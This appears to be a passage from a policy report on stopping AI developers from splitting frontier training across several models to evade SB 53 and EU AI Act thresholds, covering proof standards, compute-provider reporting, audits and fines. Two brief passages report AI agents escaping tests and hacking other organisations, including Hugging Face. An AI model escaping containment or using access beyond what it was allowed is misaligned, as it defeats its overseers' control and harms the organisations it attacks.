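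The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, drew this distinction in *Halifax plc and others v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (2006), a case about VAT schemes designed solely to avoid tax. It held that when a scheme is abusive, the tax authority can treat the transactions as they would have been without the abuse. The taxpayer must repay what it gained, but a penalty would need its own clear and unambiguous legal basis. For AI, undoing the abuse would mean giving the developer the duties it would have had for the group, including filing any overdue reports.

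The FRONTIER Act already requires different proof for different violations. The government could collect the ordinary civil penalty without proving any state of mind. A false statement in a transparency report would break the law only if the developer made it knowingly, and not if the developer acted reasonably and in good faith. If an emergency order restricted a developer's model, the developer could also challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify it, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

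A splitting clause could set these standards:

| Consequence | What the regulator should have to prove |
|---|---|
| The models count as one | The facts about compute, control and joint operation are more likely than not |
| A fine for missing reports | The developer also knew those facts, or should have known them |
| A larger fine for avoidance | Avoiding the duties was a main purpose of dividing or concealing the models |
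| A criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt, the developer concealed a group in order to evade duties it knew about |

The developer should have a defence to the ordinary fine if it followed an advance ruling or a reasonable reading of the clause. It should not face the larger fine if it would have divided the models anyway and concealed nothing. The criminal provision should leave out the word "willfully" to avoid the problem in *Ratzlaf*.

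If the law did not adopt an automatic rule, the presumption would be the next best choice where the only duties were record-keeping and a short report, because an honest developer that failed to rebut it would lose little. If the duties included outside testing that could delay a release, the regulator should have to prove purpose, or at least that no reasonable developer would have chosen the design for other reasons, as under the UK's double reasonableness test.

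With an automatic rule and these standards of proof, the developer in the invented file would have to assess the risks of the three models together. It would probably also owe an ordinary fine for missing its reports, since it knew how much compute it had used and how its router worked. The larger fine would depend on whether it could explain why all three models answered every request. If the head of training had ordered staff to delete the router logs after the investigator's first letter, that order would be far stronger evidence of a crime than the engineer's email.

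## Detecting and enforcing

A real regulator would start without the training records, router logs and engineer's email that the investigator had in the invented case, and would first need a reason to ask for them.

Suppose California enacts the revised clause, and the company with $2 billion in revenue trains its five models within 24 months, using 3 × 10^25 operations for each. It trains two on chips from one cloud company, two on chips from another, and the fifth in its own data centre. It sells all five as one product, with a router that sends programming, chemistry and other tasks to different models. It files no reports. To enforce the clause, the state must show that training the models took more than 10^26 operations in total and that the models operate jointly.

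| Who | What they know | What they often don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained each model, with how much compute, and why | How outside customers combine its models |
| Computing provider | Who rented the chips, how many, for how long, and how much data moved | What the customer trained, and which models later run together |
| Integrator | Which models its system uses and how it divides tasks among them | How much compute went into other companies' models |
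| Employees | Plans and reasons that may never reach an official record | What other teams are doing |
| Regulator | What the others report | Most of the rest |

In this case the developer is also the integrator, so it holds all the evidence and has a reason not to volunteer it. The state therefore needs another source for each fact.

### Reports from computing providers

Total compute is the easier fact to check from outside. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that computing providers verify their customers' identities, keep records of large jobs, and help regulators check what developers report. Providers already collect much of this information for billing. The proposal also covers companies that run their own data centres, since a developer could otherwise avoid the rules by calling its computing internal.

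Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, worked out how such records could reveal a training run that a developer had divided into several jobs. Their method has four steps:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what each large job is for.
2. It measures the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. If all three are high, it classes the job as training. If only one or two are, it classes the job as possible training.
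3. It reports large jobs to a central body, using a customer identifier instead of a name.
4. The central body adds up jobs that one customer ran in sequence, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total or the rate is too high, an official looks more closely.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest flagging individual jobs of 10^24 or more, so that a run at the threshold would still appear in the records if it were split into 100 equal jobs. The same flag would suit the revised clause, which ignores models with less than 10^24 operations of recent training.

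The limit on the rate depends on how long a developer is willing to wait. Seferis and Fist assume that nobody wants to spend more than about 18 months training a frontier model, because it would be out of date by the end. They would set the limit low enough that staying under it takes at least three years. For 10^26 operations, that is

10^26 / (3 years in seconds) ≈ 10^18 operations per second

or about 3,400 A100 chips at full speed. Each of the company's five models would exceed this rate if its training took the typical 100 days.

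The limit on data exchanged is based on the size of the model. Machines that train copies of one model together normally have to share their corrections after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is about 200 gigabytes per step. Unrelated jobs don't need to exchange nearly that much data.

The method assumes that providers can record these quantities without seeing the customer's code or data, and that they will identify customers and share reports. Seferis and Fist think most of this is already possible and that the missing part is an agreement to report.

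They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. This may be true for a run of 10^26 operations, but a run of 10^24 needs only about 400 A100 chips working at full speed for three months. Far more than ten companies can supply that many chips, and the reporting duty should apply to all of them.

The paper makes an analytical argument, and nobody has tested the method on real frontier training. Seferis and Fist note that the public datasets of cloud jobs aren't representative of such training. They say the method's main limit is that parts trained almost independently are hard to link.

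Enforcing the revised clause takes less information than this method provides, because the clause counts a developer's models together whether or not their training was connected. The central body could simply add up each customer's large training jobs over 24 months. In the example, the two cloud companies would each report 6 × 10^25 operations and the company's own data centre would report 3 × 10^25. None of these figures is above the threshold, but together they come to 1.5 × 10^26.

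### False alarms

Many flagged jobs will be harmless, because a job that meets only one of the three tests still counts as possible training. A chatbot built on a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so it reaches 10^24 operations after generating five trillion tokens. A customer that rented 3,400 A100 chips for one day would exceed the limit on the rate of computation, even though the job would use only 9 × 10^22 operations.

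Seferis and Fist would rather inspect some harmless jobs than miss a dangerous one. They expect the burden to be small because so few companies can afford frontier training. This argument is less convincing for jobs of 10^24 operations, which cost about $700,000 at 2024 prices.

The regulator can limit the burden of its inquiries by starting with a letter. Suppose 40 customers pass 10^26 operations within 24 months, and 25 of them already comply with SB 53 because they have a single model above the threshold. Of the other 15, 12 trained successive or unrelated models and three have undeclared groups. If the regulator writes to all 15, four out of five letters will go to companies that did nothing wrong, but each of those companies can reply with a page about its products. Sending auditors to all 15 would be much harder to justify.

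The regulator should also confirm in writing when it closes an inquiry, so that the company doesn't have to explain the same models again the following year.

### Finding out which models run together

The total of 1.5 × 10^26 gives the state a reason to write to the company, but it doesn't prove a violation, because chip rental records look the same whether the five models end up in one product or in five.

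The cheapest way to fill this gap is to make developers declare it. A law could require a yearly declaration from any developer that, with its partners, used more than 5 × 10^25 operations to train models in the past 24 months. That is half the threshold, so it would include companies that might soon cross it. The declaration would list:

- each model that took at least 10^24 operations in that period, with the compute for each training stage;
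- any earlier model that supplied its weights or served as its teacher;
- each product in which it works with other models, and how the software divides tasks among them.

If a developer signs a false declaration, the falsehood is fairly easy to prove, because the declaration will not match the router's settings on the day it was signed.

A register of systems would collect similar information from integrators. If an integrator lists three models from one developer as parts of a single system, and that developer has declared no group, the regulator can ask why. This check matters most where a developer supplies models for joint operation but doesn't run them itself. The register should be limited to large integrators, for example those above the $500 million revenue threshold in the revised clause. Pan and colleagues found that more than half of the systems they analysed used several models,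 so a register of every such system would be very large and mostly useless.

### Employees who come forward

An engineer who works on the router knows that the five models run together. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her if she told the state.

The law forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers or violations. If the five models don't count as one, their developer isn't a frontier developer, and the rule doesn't protect its employees. Even under the revised clause, an employee might not know whether she was protected until someone decided whether the models formed a group.

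SB 53 also may not cover a router engineer, because it protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who is eligible. An employee who qualifies can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that the relief is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. California's general whistleblower law might help the engineer, but she would need legal advice to know whether it applies.

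A splitting clause should therefore protect any employee or contractor who reasonably believes that a developer has an undeclared group, even if that belief is wrong.

SB 53's internal reporting rules are more useful. Large frontier developers must have an anonymous channel for raising concerns. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that these developers must share the reports and their responses with directors and officers at least quarterly. If an engineer had used this channel to report an undeclared group, the directors would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known.

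The EU's channels are wider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for people who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for companies that build systems on other companies' models. These integrators are well placed to notice when a developer sells several models as a set.

### Auditing a company's compute accounts

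If the company denies that its models work together, the state will need someone to inspect its records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes accounts that would make this much easier. Dean and Larsen designed them to let outsiders check that an AI company had moved chips from research to other uses, which is how they want companies to slow down.

Each company would log every job on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owned it, the type of chip, the hours used, the code and data, and any further jobs it started. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model and the number of tokens. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example, a company uses 64% of its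 compute for research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serve customers, and 7% is idle.

With two more fields in the same log, an auditor could answer both questions about a group of models. The first field would record which weights each training job started from, so that the auditor could count every stage once. The second would hold a number that stays with a user's request as it passes from model to model, so that the auditor could see, without reading what the user wrote, whether the models operate jointly.

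The log uses chip-hours, but the law counts operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, 21 million chip-hours come to

2.1 × 10^7 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

which is one of the company's five models. All five would take about 105 million chip-hours.

An auditor could compare the log with the providers' reports. If the providers recorded 105 million hours of training and the log contains only 80 million, the missing 25 million are enough to train another model of the same size. The auditor could then ask the company about those hours. The company may have a good explanation, such as failed runs that it forgot to log.

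Dean and Larsen think their basic version isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to misreport. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. For a company that uses 10^27 operations a year, that would be 6 × 10^25 operations, or the compute for two of the five models. The method would work better on smaller companies, where 6% is less than the compute for one model. A splitting clause with light duties would also give companies much less reason to cheat than a slowdown would.

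The proposal is new, and Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote when they reposted it that they weren't very confident in any given detail. They suggest that companies start by including the accounts in their SB 53 frameworks, then move to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. A company that says it is below the threshold has no SB 53 framework, so a splitting clause would have to require the accounts separately. Reports every two weeks would be excessive for this purpose. A company would only need to keep the log and show it to an auditor if the regulator had a reason to ask.

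*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) favours third-party auditors, ideally with government support. California has begun to prepare for this with two bills that its Governor has signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

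### What the EU can do now

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can ask a provider for documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance, according to RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. This power covers models both above and below the 10^25 threshold.

The Office can also test a model itself on two grounds, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces. It may evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it has received isn't enough to assess compliance, or a model that poses systemic risk in order to investigate that risk. In both cases it must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

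A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission opens and closes proceedings, and how a provider can respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The law firm CMS reported that the draft allowed the Commission to require access to source code, weights and the computers that run a model. That access would be enough to show whether a router connects several models.

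The Office started using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*).

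In October, the Commission sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission said it had only requested information so far and was still assessing the replies.

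None of the reported requests was about splitting, but a problem raised by the October inquiry could also arise in a splitting case. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during testing. A developer that ran a group of models only inside its own laboratory could likewise argue that the Act doesn't cover them.

If an investigation finds a violation, the Commission can fine the provider or require it to reduce the risk. A spokesman said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, about one for each company that received the first requests, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

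These powers alone wouldn't solve the problem of splitting, because the AI Act doesn't add up the training compute of separate models. If the Office asked a company about fifteen models, each trained with 10^25 operations, that it ran as one product, the answers would mainly help the Commission decide whether to designate one of them.

### What California can do now

California relies much more on what companies report. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of how to implement SB 53, is named for this approach, in which the government checks what companies disclose about their own safety practices. The study treats which companies the law should cover as one of the main implementation choices. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

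Checking for splitting is the weak part of SB 53. The law doesn't give the state power to test models comparable to the AI Office's. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that SB 53 left out the yearly outside audits and the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. The attorney general can seek penalties based on the severity of a violation, but must first find out about the violation.

Incident reports are unlikely to reveal splitting. Developers must report incidents including tampering, loss of control and a model's deliberate evasion of safeguards, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, but a company that considers itself below the threshold won't report any. The law can also miss serious incidents at a large developer that nobody suspects of splitting. SB 53 didn't cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover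 the first rogue AI hacks*.

The independent testing in the state's November recommendations would change this. Until the legislature acts on them, a California clause against splitting would need its own power to demand records. It should let the attorney general request a developer's training log and router settings once the provider reports show a total above the threshold, and appoint an auditor if the developer's response is incomplete.

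### Keeping the information confidential

AI companies don't want their rivals to know how much compute they are using, because it reveals what they are about to release. Providers can keep most of the sensitive information out of their reports, since they need to send only the amount of compute, the time and the customer's identifier, not the code or the data.

If each cloud company assigns its own customer identifiers, the central body can't tell when two of them serve the same customer, a problem Seferis and Fist don't discuss in detail. The central body should issue the identifiers itself, link those of affiliates, and keep customers' names in a separate file. Its staff would open that file only when a total passed the threshold.

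Seferis and Fist would also let providers share the reports with each other. The reports should go only to the regulator, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft build AI models as well as renting out chips, and sharing would let each learn about its competitors' training.

Hardware may eventually reduce how much a regulator has to see. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could develop "confidential computing" services that would let a customer prove facts about a computing job without revealing its data. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into AI chips would take two to four years, so a clause that has to work now can't depend on it.

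### Developers in several countries

Suppose the company trains three of its models in California and two in Norway. Californian providers would report 9 × 10^25 operations and the Norwegian provider 6 × 10^25, if Norway required reports. Neither country would see a total above 10^26.

Heim and colleagues argue that computing providers' duties need to be multilateral, because developers could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight. Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, since the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a procedure. They suggest that providers might start exchanging information voluntarily before such an agreement.

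A legislature can act without a treaty by requiring the developer's declaration to cover training anywhere in the world, as a condition of offering the models within its territory. The EU already regulates models sold there wherever the provider trained them, and requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative as a contact for the AI Office. The regulator would still find the foreign part of a declaration harder to check. Two regulators with similar laws could help each other by exchanging only the totals for customers above an agreed level, such as 5 × 10^25 operations.

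### From the first letter to a remedy

In the original example, all the training takes place where the state can get reports. The central body notices the total in March, and the attorney general gives the company 30 days to explain it. In April, the company replies that the five models are separate products. In May, the router engineer contacts the attorney general, who appoints an auditor. The auditor samples the logs and finds that programming questions go to one model and chemistry questions to another, which is joint operation under the revised clause.

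The company can still try to show that the group is no more dangerous than its best model. If it fails, it must meet SB 53's duties for the combined product. It can keep selling the product in the meantime, unless the assessment reveals a serious danger. It would also owe one fine for the missing reports and another for its false answer in April.

These fines have to be large enough to matter. A company that combined its models for ordinary reasons might be tempted simply not to declare them, which would save it the assumed $8 million a year. If the state discovers 30% of undeclared groups, the fine has to be above

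$8 million / 0.3 ≈ $27 million

before silence becomes a bad bet on financial grounds alone. If the state discovers 80% of them, $10 million is enough. SB 53's penalties for a year's missing documents would reach at most about $8 million, so California would need a higher cap for undeclared groups, however good its detection became. The EU's maximum fine, about $60 million for this company, would be sufficient even if the chance of discovery were only 15%.

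Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer should also have to update its declaration before releasing a model that would bring a group above the threshold, instead of waiting for the yearly deadline.
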